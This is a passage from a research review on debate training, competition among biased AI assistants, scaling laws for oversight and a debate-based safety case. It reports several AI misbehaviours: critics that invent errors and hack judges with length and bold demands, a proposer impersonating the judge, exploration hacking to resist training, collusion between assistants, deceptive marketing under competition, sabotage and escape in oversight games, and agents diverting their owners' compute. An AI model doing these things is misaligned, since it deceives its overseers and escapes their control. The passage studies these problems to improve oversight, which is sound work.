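In another test, the proposer was instructed to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and reach a wrong answer. Accuracy started very low because the proposer usually obeyed early in training, although it sometimes revealed its instructions. One solution contained the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Accuracy later recovered to about the same peak as in training without these instructions.

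This happened with RLAIF as well as with debate, so it was mostly due to reinforcement learning. A correct solution is usually easier to defend than an incorrect one, and the model learned to ignore an instruction that lowered its reward. As usual, the judge remained reliable for longer with debate than with RLAIF.

With the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues also told the critic to argue for the wrong verdict. The critic invented errors in the proposer's arithmetic, the judge often believed it, and training never corrected this. The proposer's peak accuracy was still about the same as when the critic had normal instructions.

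An instruction to mislead is a mild form of misalignment because training can easily override it. A model that acquired its own goal in earlier training might be much harder to change, and Kenton and colleagues leave that case to future work. Two such models might also cooperate to fool the judge. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that debate gives an accurate signal only if both agents try as hard as they can to win. They would therefore start debate training with models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude.

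### Why the critic needs a word limit

These results depended on a seemingly minor rule that limited the length of the critique. In preliminary experiments without this limit, Kenton and colleagues found that critiques grew much longer. Because the judge favoured long texts, the critic soon won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed.

Reinforcement learning depends on differences in reward. If a correct solution wins six verdicts out of eight and an incorrect one wins two, the proposer learns to write more solutions like the first. If both lose to a long critique, they earn the same reward and the proposer learns nothing from the comparison. Any remaining difference in reward may reflect style more than mathematics.

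Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with each extra word. The critic could still reason privately at any length. All three limits led to similar accuracy, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate. Limits above 150 words remain untested.

The 150-word limit may leave too little room to explain a subtle error. A critic that finds a gap in a long proof may need to show why the gap matters, and the judge might wrongly dismiss a short objection. Longer critiques could help an honest critic explain the error, but they could also help a dishonest critic overwhelm the judge, and the word limit prevents both.

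Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the ideal critic to a lawyer who argues a client's case whether or not the client is guilty. They don't mind if the critic lies, because developers discard its critiques after training and keep only the proposer's first answer. But they concede that in practice the critics also relied on bold type and demands that the judge find a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". They regard this as judge hacking and one of the main drawbacks of their method.

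Brown-Cohen and Kenton think the critic has an advantage because it speaks second and can adapt to the solution, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible objection. This makes the training conservative, since only a very convincing solution will win. But it also means the proposer may have to satisfy even unreasonable objections. The 2018 theory doesn't cover this problem because it assumes a judge without systematic errors.

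#### The difficulty of convincing a judge of the truth

Kenton and colleagues tried two other rewards for the critic, in both cases freezing the proposer and using the correct answers to train the critic. When they rewarded the critic for marking solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict.

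The critic could therefore tell right from wrong more easily than it could persuade the judge. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or may have stuck too closely to its initial judgment, and either problem would limit what debate can achieve.

Several simpler ideas also failed. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking than ordinary RLAIF, because the judge's choices depended on more than correctness. Making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. In preliminary runs, debates that allowed a draw or used a frozen critic did no better than RLAIF. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer.

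### Experiments with different results

Other recent work makes that conclusion less certain. In an experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, another team trained debaters on competition mathematics with a weaker judge. The proposer's accuracy rose more than it did without a critic, but the judge rejected more and more correct solutions because the critic condemned everything in strong language. In a version with four turns, the critic learned to approve the solution at first and attack it only in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

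The same team also tried a judge as capable as the debaters. The critic's attacks took longer to have an effect, but debate no longer had a clear advantage over training without a critic. This fits the condition Elasky and colleagues proposed, that a critic has to be better than the judge at assessing solutions. The published comparison covers one run of each method, so the differences are uncertain.

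Kenton and colleagues think an important difference is that the other team's problems were too easy. The model could already solve most of them, so the team had to restrict the model's reasoning to leave room for improvement. This may partly explain the contrast, since a model with little mathematics left to learn can gain more reward by becoming persuasive.

But the length of the critiques probably explains more. Kenton and colleagues' critic dominated the debate when it had no word limit, even though the problems were hard. The other team's critic could write up to 768 tokens, or several hundred words, and in the four-turn version it also spoke last. Both experiments therefore indicate that a critic that can write at length tends to exploit the judge.

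The two papers report different effects on the proposer, whose accuracy collapsed in one and kept rising in the other. A critic that wins most debates can still provide a useful training signal if good solutions lose less often than bad ones, but very little signal remains once it wins almost all of them. Where accuracy kept rising, training may have ended before the critic became that dominant.

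#### A cheaper substitute for training

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment examined the critic's role without training any model. Its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. After every possible exchange, a weaker judge estimated the chance that the solution was correct. The researchers could then simulate training by choosing the responses that did best with the judge.

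The method is called best-of-n. It draws n responses at random from a pool of N and keeps the one with the highest score. If k is a response's rank in the pool, with k = N for the best, the chance of choosing it is

P(k) = (k / N)ⁿ − ((k − 1) / N)ⁿ.

With N = 50 and n = 1, every solution has a 2% chance of being chosen. With n = 10, the judge's favourite has a chance of about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and the worst ones have almost none. A larger n therefore simulates longer training. The critic's best response is the one that most lowers the judge's opinion of the solution.

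Arcadia Alignment tried this on 28 problems from programming, formal proofs and ARC-AGI-1, an earlier collection of the kind of grid puzzles that Elasky and colleagues used.

| Change to the method | Programming | Formal proofs | Grid puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose solutions that the judge likes, no critic | Accuracy fell | Judge hacking | Up about 20 points |
| Add a critic | Reduced judge hacking | Reduced judge hacking | – |
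| Add a rebuttal | Helped | Harmed | Helped |
| Choose the critiques that work best on the judge | Almost no effect | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |

The last row is surprising because a stronger opponent in a zero-sum game should force the proposer to improve. A follow-up comment on the study suggests that the benefit came mostly from averaging. Scoring a solution against many ordinary critiques gave a more reliable estimate of its quality, so the critics may have helped for much the same reason that voting does. Picking the harshest critique added little except in programming debates with a rebuttal.

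On some programming problems, better critiques did help because they contained a concrete counterexample. One problem asked how many random moves a walker needs on average to visit every point of a small network. For a row of three points with the walker starting in the middle, the formula in the proposer's program gave 6. A weak critique also gave 6 and left the judge undecided. A strong critique gave 4, and the judge firmly rejected the program. The true average is 5, so the judge was right to reject the program but missed the critic's error.

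#### Whether the critic needs training

The results from Google DeepMind and Arcadia Alignment may not conflict. Best-of-n can only choose among responses the model already writes, and it treats each problem separately. Training can make a rare trick common across all problems, as happened when the RLAIF proposer learned to impersonate the judge. A fixed critic may therefore be good enough for a model's current solutions but fail once training changes them. Arcadia Alignment notes this limitation and suggests that a better critic might matter only after the proposer has learned to get past an ordinary one.

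Their debaters also could not reason privately before speaking. The critics often claimed several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them. Results from choosing the best of these critiques may be a poor guide to what a critic could learn if it could think first.

Kenton and colleagues' evidence that training the critic helps comes from preliminary runs, in which the frozen critic may have differed from the trained one in ways besides training. A direct comparison would train the same proposer against a frozen critic and against a trained one, with equal word limits and learning rates. Until someone reports this comparison, it is reasonable to believe that adding a critic helps, but too early to attribute the benefit to competition between the two agents.

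### Beyond mathematics

Hacking is easy to measure in mathematics, but debate may be better suited to other tasks. Kenton and colleagues' judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, even if the reasoning was flawed. A critic could find a mistake in the reasoning without proving the answer wrong, so the judge sometimes had to solve the problem itself. If the debate were about whether the reasoning was sound, one proven mistake could be enough to decide it.

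Developers would want debate mostly for work that has no clear final answer, such as writing maintainable code, conducting open-ended research and weighing conflicting values. A persuasive but empty argument may be harder to recognise in such work than in mathematics, and no experiment has yet shown that debate training prevents reward hacking on these tasks.

Basing the rewards on theory may not be enough either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models in a prover-estimator game about long texts. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but still present the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives.

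Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing debate on less clear-cut tasks by using a third, more powerful model that takes no part in the training. A small judge would provide the rewards, and the powerful model's verdicts would be used in place of correct answers. This would show whether debate brings a weak judge's verdicts closer to a strong judge's, though it would miss any mistake that both make.

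## Competition between assistants with different aims

Debate training rewards an agent for convincing the judge. The company behind a commercial AI assistant may care more about what the user does next, such as which product she buys. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) ask whether a user can get good advice from several such assistants when none of them fully shares her aims. Their example is a doctor who consults AI models from rival drug companies. Each model tends to recommend effective drugs over useless ones, but is also biased towards its own company's products.

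### How the model works

The model combines two ideas from economics. One is the Stackelberg game, in which some players (the leaders) commit to a strategy first, and the others (the followers) see it before choosing their own. Here the assistants are the leaders and the user is the follower. Releasing a language model is such a commitment, because its weights stay fixed while users learn how it behaves.

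Bayesian persuasion describes how an informed sender can influence a receiver's decision by choosing what to reveal. The sender commits to a rule that determines its message in each situation. The receiver knows this rule, updates her beliefs correctly on seeing the message, and then does what is best for her. Lying achieves little because she knows how often each message is true, but the sender can still be vague or selective.

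Collina and colleagues extend Bayesian persuasion to several senders, long conversations and receivers who have information of their own. The game goes as follows:

1. Each assistant commits to a conversation rule, which determines its replies given what it knows and what the user has written.
2. The user learns the rules and decides how to question the assistants and how to act on their answers.
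3. The user and the assistants each receive some information about the state of the world, which determines how good each action is for her.
4. The user talks to each assistant separately for a fixed number of rounds.
5. She acts. Her action and the state of the world determine everybody's utility, a number that measures how much they like the outcome.

Collina and colleagues study Nash equilibria among the assistants, which are combinations of rules in which no assistant could do better by changing only its own rule.

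### Two shopping assistants with opposite biases

Suppose a shopper is choosing between two laptops, North and South. The one that suits her better is worth 7 points to her and the other is worth 3. As far as she knows, North has a 60% chance of being the better one. Two assistants know which one is better. The North assistant's utility equals the shopper's utility, plus 3 points if she buys North or minus 3 if she buys South. The South assistant has the opposite bias.

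| Purchase | Shopper | North assistant | South assistant | Average of the assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, when North is better | 7 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| North, when South is better | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| South, when South is better | 7 | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| South, when North is better | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

If the North assistant were the only one, it would reveal nothing. The shopper would always buy North and average 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 3 = 5.4 points.

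The South assistant would need a cleverer rule, such as recommending South whenever South is better and in slightly less than two thirds of the cases where North is better. A recommendation of South would then be slightly more likely to be right than wrong, so the shopper would follow it. She would buy South almost 80% of the time, although it is the better laptop only 40% of the time, and she would still average about 5.4 points.

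Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, prove a more general limit on how much a single biased assistant can help. In their model, a user answers a series of yes-or-no questions, and the assistant wants her to say yes as often as possible. With its help, she gets at most 1.5 times as many answers right as she would without it. If the questions are unrelated to each other, she gains nothing.

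Now suppose the shopper can choose between the two shopping assistants and uses the one that gives her better results on average. Honest advice from either assistant would bring her 7 points, and the North assistant would then average 7.6 points and the South assistant 6.4.

The assistants' points always add up to twice the shopper's. If she averages less than 7, they average less than 14 between them, so at least one of them gets less than it would by giving honest advice. That assistant can gain by becoming honest, because the shopper will then choose it. For example, if neither assistant reveals anything and she always buys North, the South assistant averages 2.4 points, and honesty would raise this to 6.4. The shopper therefore averages at least 7 points in every equilibrium.

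Unlike debaters in a zero-sum game, these assistants gain nothing from being chosen. They care only about which laptop she buys.

However, the assistants have to respond to each other. If each used the rule that would be best for it alone, the shopper would average about 5.4 points even if she listened to both. Collina and colleagues prove the same point with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. If the lawyers ignore each other, the judge's average utility is 5/3, the same as if she convicted every defendant without listening to anyone. If she knew the truth, it would be 2.

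### The convex-hull condition

The shopper does well because the assistants' biases cancel. Collina and colleagues state this condition as

|Σ_i w_i U_i(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every action a and every state of the world y,

where

- u(a, y) is the user's utility from action a in state y
- U_i(a, y) is assistant i's utility from the same action and state
- w_i is the weight of assistant i (no weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1)
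- c is a constant
- ε is the largest error

The convex hull of the assistants' utility functions is the set of all their weighted averages. The condition requires the user's utility to lie within ε of one of these averages, after allowing for a constant difference c. An assistant can therefore rate every option higher than the user does by the same amount without violating the condition.

In the laptop example, both weights are ½ and ε is 0. The biases don't have to be equally strong. If the South assistant's bias were only 1 point, a weight of ¾ for South and ¼ for North would cancel the two biases. The weights only have to exist, and nobody has to calculate them or use them to combine the advice.

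#### When both assistants have the same bias

Suppose instead that both assistants favour North by 3 points, perhaps because both learned from reviews that North's manufacturer paid for. Any weighted average of their utilities then equals the North assistant's column in the table, so the smallest possible ε is 3.

Collina and colleagues' result guarantees the user what an aligned assistant would give her, minus 2ε. For the shopper, that is 7 − 2 × 3 = 1 point, which is less than she would get by buying the wrong laptop every time, so the guarantee is no use to her. If both assistants choose to reveal nothing, she always buys North and averages 5.4 points. This is the best outcome for both assistants, so neither has a reason to offer better advice. Adding ten more assistants with the same bias wouldn't change this.

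Assistants that compete over one thing can also share an interest in another. If two assistants recommend rival laptops but both earn a commission on extended warranties, their competition gives neither a reason to tell the shopper that she doesn't need a warranty.

### What the theorems guarantee

Collina and colleagues prove three main results. In the table, U_aligned is the user's expected utility with a single assistant that fully shares her aims. U_informed is her expected utility if she also knew everything the assistants know. Utilities run from 0 to 1.

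| What the user does | Assumption besides the convex-hull condition | Minimum in every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Consults every assistant and responds optimally | An aligned assistant could tell her exactly which action is best | U_aligned − 2ε |
| Consults every assistant, reports her honest estimates and usually picks a good action | Her information is worth less to her once she has the assistants' information | U_informed − 2ε − further errors |
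| Tries the assistants and then uses only the best one | None | U_aligned − 2ε |

The first result needs its extra assumption because the proof compares what happens when different assistants become honest, and the user must take the same actions whichever one does. This is true if an honest assistant can tell her the best action, since she will then take it regardless of who told her.

The second result replaces this with a weaker requirement, that she can learn roughly how good each action is. But it also requires her to choose by "quantal response", picking each action a with probability proportional to exp(λμ_a), where μ_a is her estimate of its utility. A larger λ makes her more likely to choose the action she estimates is best.

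The errors in the second result shrink as the conversation gets longer, but very slowly. One of them is 10ζ^(1/3), where ζ is the remaining disagreement between the user's estimates and an assistant's. The proof gives an upper bound of 3|A| / (ζ²δ) rounds to reach that level of agreement, where |A| is the number of actions and δ is the chance of failure. With two actions and δ = 0.01, the bound for reducing this error to 0.1 is 600 trillion rounds. Real conversations might converge much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

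The third result is the most useful because it requires no assumption about how much an assistant can communicate, and its setup resembles a company testing several AI models and signing a contract for one.

### The experiments

Collina and colleagues first tested whether a weighted average of several models can match a user better than any single model does. They used 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. The "user" was GPT-4.1 mini with instructions to judge by common sense, and the assistants were the same model with 100 rewordings of those instructions. A second test used film ratings from MovieLens. The user's utility was the average rating by real people, and the model was given 100 versions of a prompt to rate films like an ordinary viewer.

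The researchers fitted the weights on part of the data and measured the squared error on the rest. With all 100 assistants, the best weighted average had an error 52% lower than the best single assistant's on ETHICS and 71% lower on MovieLens. Assistants based on six different personas, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst for the moral scenarios, gave similar results.

They also used survey answers from real people and nine language models. Weighted combinations of the models again matched individual people better than the best single model did.

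These tests measure average error, while the condition limits the largest error over all actions and states, so a 52% reduction in average error doesn't show how large ε is. Collina and colleagues point out that the proof of the third result needs the condition to hold only for outcomes that could occur in an equilibrium or under the aligned assistant's rule.

A second set of experiments simulated the competition itself, using three small tables of utilities with five or six assistants each. In one table, the assistants represented fans of different film genres, and the user's utility was the average rating across all viewers. The assistants took turns changing their rules until none could gain from another change. Collina and colleagues also searched for the equilibrium that was worst for the user.

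Her utility sometimes equalled the theoretical minimum but never fell below it. In most cases, adding just a second assistant helped considerably. The later conference version of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* adds that competition doesn't always help when the condition fails. A program calculated the assistants' moves from the tables, so these simulations confirm the mathematics but don't test whether language models would compete in this way.

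### Whether real assistants differ enough

Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition could hold even if every developer tries to build the same aligned assistant. Suppose each attempt misses the user's preferences at random, with no tendency in any direction. The average of many attempts will then be close to what she wants. With k independent assistants, the condition holds with probability at least 1 − δ if

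k > ln(2|A||Y| / δ) / (2ε²),

where |Y| is the number of possible states. For ten actions, ten states, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this takes about 1,660 assistants.

The number matters less than the assumption that the errors are independent and average out to zero. Comparisons of wrong answers show that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The film experiment also contradicts the assumption. If the errors had been random, averaging should have removed most of them, but a simple average of the 100 assistants matched viewers less well than the best single assistant.

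Collina and colleagues reply that the assistants don't need to be right on average, because the theorems allow unequal weights, and the weighted averages did much better. This is a good reply if some assistants err in the opposite direction from the others, but no choice of weights can remove a bias they all share.

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, finds a related limit in a model of an economy where AI agents can divert computing power from their owners' work to their own tasks. Diversion makes useful computing power scarcer and more valuable, which encourages agents to return to productive work. But this market discipline weakens if diversion also raises the risk of a loss that affects everyone.

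### Whether the same assistants can serve everybody

The 2025 model has one user, or many users with identical preferences. A follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), allows for users with different preferences. It distinguishes providers that can adapt their assistant to each user from those that must offer everyone the same one, as with a model that anybody can download.

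If providers can personalise, a version of the convex-hull condition is enough to protect every user. Only some of the providers have to satisfy it, so new providers with other biases don't remove the protection.

Without personalisation, the same condition allows an equilibrium in which nobody learns anything useful. Suppose two providers serve two customers, Ann and Ben. The first provider wants Ann to buy the right product, but cares twice as much that Ben buys nothing. The second has the same preferences with Ann and Ben swapped. A provider that informs one customer has to inform the other as well, so both providers prefer to say nothing. If they could personalise, the first would inform Ann and the second would inform Ben.

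Under some additional assumptions, a stricter condition restores the guarantee for shared assistants. It requires each provider's utility to be close to a weighted sum of the users' utilities, again without negative weights. When the researchers compared language models with demographic groups in the survey data, the errors for this condition were about 40% larger than for the weaker one, and some groups were harder to match than others.

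Personalisation therefore helps in this model, even though it could also let a provider manipulate each user separately. Competition prevents this manipulation, so a user whose only available assistants share a bias would not have the same protection.

### Whether a user can check the condition

The shopper doesn't need to know the weights, but she needs some reason to believe they exist. To check directly, she would have to know her own utility and every assistant's utility for each action and state. The experiments could fit weights only because they had the user's scores. Collina and colleagues leave open the question of how to audit a market for this condition.

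She could instead try the assistants and see which gives the best results, as the third theorem assumes. This is feasible for laptops, because after a few weeks she will know whether she likes the one she bought. It is much harder for work beyond human judgement, because she may never find out whether the advice was good. She might then not choose an assistant that became honest, and the proof depends on her choosing it. This is probably a more serious problem for superalignment than the convex-hull condition.

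*Moloch's Bargain* found that models can become more deceptive when trained to compete for an audience that rewards persuasive messages. In simulations, training models to win customers increased sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In simulated elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. The models behaved this way even when instructed to be truthful. The theorems assume that the user knows how reliable each message is. These results don't contradict the theorems, but they suggest that the theorems depend heavily on that assumption.

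Collina and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the user draws the right conclusions from everything she hears and the assistants find an equilibrium of a very complex game. Yachbes and Tardos note that even computing one sender's best response to the others is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Assistants with long-term memory might also change their behaviour over time and so no longer be committed to a fixed rule. Collina and colleagues expect that modelling such assistants will require a different theory.

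### Whether the assistants could coordinate

In a Nash equilibrium, no assistant can gain by changing its rule alone, but assistants might still gain by agreeing to change their rules together. Collina and colleagues do not analyse such agreements, though the laptop example shows when one would benefit the assistants.

When the assistants' biases are opposite and equal in size, their points add up to twice the shopper's. Any agreement that lowers her points leaves them with fewer to share, so they have no reason to make it.

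This changes if one company has much more money at stake. Suppose each of the North assistant's points is worth $10 to its company and each of the South assistant's points is worth $1. If both assistants reveal nothing instead of giving honest advice, the North company's average rises from $76 to $84, while the South company's falls from $6.40 to $2.40. North could pay South $6 to keep quiet, and both companies would be $2 better off than with honest advice. The shopper's average would drop from 7 points to 5.4. The convex-hull condition would still hold, because it covers the companies' preferences but not payments between them.

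The companies might not even need to pay each other. If South had more money at stake in phones, each could keep quiet about the product that mattered more to the other. Such an agreement could last if each expected to keep doing business and could see when the other broke it.

Users can also be harmed without any agreement between competitors. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes how an online platform can exploit an AI shopping agent's sensitivity to where information appears on a page. Better aligning the agent with the consumer reduced the harm only modestly, because an agent can follow its instructions faithfully and still make poor decisions.

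The overseer could set the agents' rewards instead of relying on the interests they already have. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) develop a framework for doing this when the overseer knows neither the agents' preferences nor their abilities. Their methods include making one agent's reward depend on another's performance and scoring agents using their peers' reports. The framework is preliminary, and they have so far applied it only to simplified theoretical examples.

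## Oversight as the capability gap widens, and the safety case for debate

Rules that get honest answers out of today's agents may stop working once the agents are far more capable than their overseer. Most debate experiments cover only a few capability gaps between judge and debaters, so they provide little evidence of how fast oversight gets worse as the gap grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measured oversight across many pairs of models and extrapolated the results to larger gaps.

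### How skill at oversight depends on capability

Engels and colleagues describe oversight as a game. The overseen system tries to deceive the overseer or get past it, and the overseer tries to prevent this. Each model plays both roles and receives a separate Elo rating for each. Elo ratings come from chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. Here the overseer's chance of winning is

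p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_S − E_O) / 400)),

where E_O is the overseer's rating and E_S is the overseen system's. With equal ratings, p is 50%. An overseer who is 200 points behind wins about 24% of the time. One who is 400 points behind wins 1 / (1 + 10) = 1/11 of the time, or about 9%.

For general capability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. This is an imperfect measure, because people may reward an agreeable style as well as ability. They then assumed that skill in either role follows general capability in three stages:

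- Below a certain level, a model can't play the game at all, and a little more capability makes no difference.
- Above that level, each extra point of general capability adds α points of skill.
- At some higher level, the model plays as well as anyone can, and more capability adds nothing. Competent players of noughts and crosses have reached this stage.

The pattern roughly held when models wrote programs to play a simple counting game.

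The slope α can differ between the two roles. Suppose it is 0.5 for overseers and 1 for overseen systems. If a new generation of models is 200 points more capable, it gains 100 points as overseers and 200 as overseen systems. Oversight gets harder even though both sides improved equally in general capability.

### The debate result

In the debate game, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are the systems being overseen. Two debaters argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge picked a winner without seeing the source article, if the question had one. Thirteen language models took part, with 20 questions from each of four collections.

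The judges' ratings rose with general capability on questions about common misconceptions, while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. Results were similar for stories and logic puzzles. Both ratings were mostly flat on a collection of yes-or-no questions.

The flat line for debaters is encouraging because it suggests more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge. Engels and colleagues expected this, since the debaters oppose each other. But stronger debaters evidently didn't help the judge either, whereas Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. The rising line for judges is harder to interpret. A more capable judge is more likely to know the answer already, and the ratings don't separate that knowledge from what the judge learned from the debate.

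The gap between two chatbots may also poorly represent the gap between people and superhuman AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that if a judge model reasons too poorly about the arguments, it would give a very noisy training signal.

### Chains in which each model oversees the next

If a gap is too wide for one overseer, developers could try to cross it in smaller steps. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If this succeeds, the stronger model counts as trusted and oversees the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. They divide the gap in general capability into n equal steps, and every step has to succeed, so the chance of success is

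p_chain = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Adding steps makes each step easier, but every added step is another chance to fail. Suppose a game favours overseers by 400 points when both sides are equally capable, and α is 1 for both roles. The aim is to oversee a system 400 points more capable than the first overseer.

| Steps | Overseer's advantage at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all succeed |
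|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 points | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 267 points | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 300 points | 85% | 52% |

Two steps are best here, but without the built-in advantage, adding a second step would lower the success rate from 9% to 6%.

Engels and colleagues applied this calculation to debate and three other games, using the best number of steps for each. The table shows their estimates for a gap of 400 points.

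| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7% is far higher than those of the other games, but a judge who picked a side at random in a single debate would be right 50% of the time. Random play almost never wins the other games. The result is therefore very little evidence that debate works at this capability gap.

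It is also an extrapolation, because the weakest and strongest models in the study were only 274 points apart. Engels and colleagues didn't run the chains but calculated their results from single games, and they note that real steps may depend on each other in ways that make errors more or less likely to accumulate. A more basic problem for debate is that winning means reaching the right verdict on a question, which alone doesn't make the debaters trustworthy enough to oversee the next model.

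In all four games, the estimated chance of success generally falls as the gap grows, though for debate it levels off at around 50%. If this is right, a protocol that works for one generation of models may not work for the next. Developers would have to retest it with each generation and keep improving their overseers so that the gap stays small.

If each use of oversight has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure reaches 50% after 69 uses. Developers who rely on oversight therefore need some reason to believe that a few failures won't be disastrous.

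### A safety case for debate

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline what such an argument could look like for a system trained by debate. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and include Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal. Many of the details are hypothetical, and they leave blanks in the argument where they know of no evidence for a claim.

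Their example is an AI agent, slightly more capable than people, that does AI research inside a company. It works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours, which would replace one to two weeks of human work. It then sends back a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as a paper with false results. The argument has four claims:

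1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, meaning that neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, this share stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with an error rate of ε.

#### Has training reached an equilibrium?

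If rewards and accuracy stop changing, training has probably converged. The accuracy of Kenton and colleagues' proposer levelled off. But a model can converge on a strategy that beats all similar strategies and still miss a much better one.

Buhl and colleagues want a proof that good strategies exist for debaters with realistic computing power, and some reason to think that training will find them. They offer only weak evidence for the second point. Known algorithms can quickly solve a related kind of game if it is small enough to write out as a table, but debate is too large for that. They also worry that spelling out a model's intuitions might take enormously long chains of argument.

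Their main concern is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them. For example, if a critic always withholds a strong objection to keep people from learning about it, the critic never earns a reward for raising it, and training can't make the objection more common. The reward still levels off, as it would in an honest equilibrium.

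Buhl and colleagues need what they call an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model isn't giving up large rewards in this way. They don't know how to obtain one. One idea is to freeze the prover and continue training its opponent. If the prover's reward hardly falls, they would count that as evidence against exploration hacking. Another idea is to estimate from a trusted model how much reward better exploration should bring.

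When they wrote this, nobody had shown that a model could resist training in this way. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained models to hold back and found that some then resisted further reinforcement learning, although monitoring could detect these simple forms of resistance. This makes the threat more credible but doesn't show that models would develop the behaviour by themselves.

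#### Does winning require correct answers?

Superhuman work can't be checked against known correct answers, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure, M. M follows every possible argument and counterargument to its end and has a simulated human judge decide each one. Running M would take far too much computation. Buhl and colleagues need to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true.

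Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that obfuscated arguments would no longer win. They have now proved the first part, but only for stable arguments, which small errors in the subclaims don't overturn. It is unknown how many research questions have such arguments. There is also little to test the protocol on, and UK AISI would like others to create a data set for studying obfuscated arguments.

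The second part is harder because some truths may be difficult to argue for step by step, such as an experienced researcher's sense that a project is promising, and some falsehoods may survive step-by-step checking. For example, a debater could use "improvement" to mean higher accuracy in one subclaim and lower cost in another, so that each subclaim is true but the conclusion doesn't follow. Cross-examination can catch this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

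The judges must also be free of large systematic errors. The best evidence on this comes from trial debates, and it is not reassuring. In Carro and colleagues' study, fewer than 60% of people chose the right claim after a debate about unfamiliar science. Judges in the safety case might do much better, since they would decide only the last small subclaim. Results from tasks with known answers may also not carry over to tasks without them. Elasky and colleagues express a similar reservation about their own experiment, which tested whether debate gives a more accurate reward signal, as the safety case requires, but not whether training on that signal makes a model honest.

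A model would imitate the human judges during training, because people couldn't judge enough debates. Developers would then have to show that the model imitates the judges accurately and has no aims of its own.

Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this, because in its mathematical model, noise in the judge's feedback can disproportionately reduce the accuracy of learning. It is unclear how closely this model resembles the training of a large language model, but researchers could measure the effect of random errors.

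#### Will the agent stay honest in deployment?

An agent that was honest in training might behave differently when it meets new kinds of tasks or realises that training is over. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose never stopping training. Debates would evaluate every answer and action in the data centre, and developers would regularly update the model with the same rewards as before. Buhl and colleagues consider this step fairly straightforward, but it still needs evidence that updates happen often enough and reach every copy of the model.

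As an additional check, a separately trained version of the model debates the finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If a single check missed 10% of false papers, five independent checks would miss one in 100,000, but copies of one model tend to share mistakes.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between the errors copies of a model make when judging the same answers, where 1 means they always err together. On one test, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. The models judged ordinary answers rather than debates, but repeated checks by one model probably add much less protection than the same number of independent checks would.

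#### How many errors are tolerable?

Buhl and colleagues treat every remaining error as if the agent had chosen it to do as much damage as possible, so the setting must be one where a few bad actions can't do much harm.

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, its error rate ε is 1%, and successful sabotage requires 30 bad actions. The agent would make 10 errors per run on average. If the errors occurred at random, the chance of 30 or more in one run would be less than one in a million. But over 100 runs, the same error rate allows about 1,000 bad actions. An agent that could choose when to err might put 30 of them into a single run.

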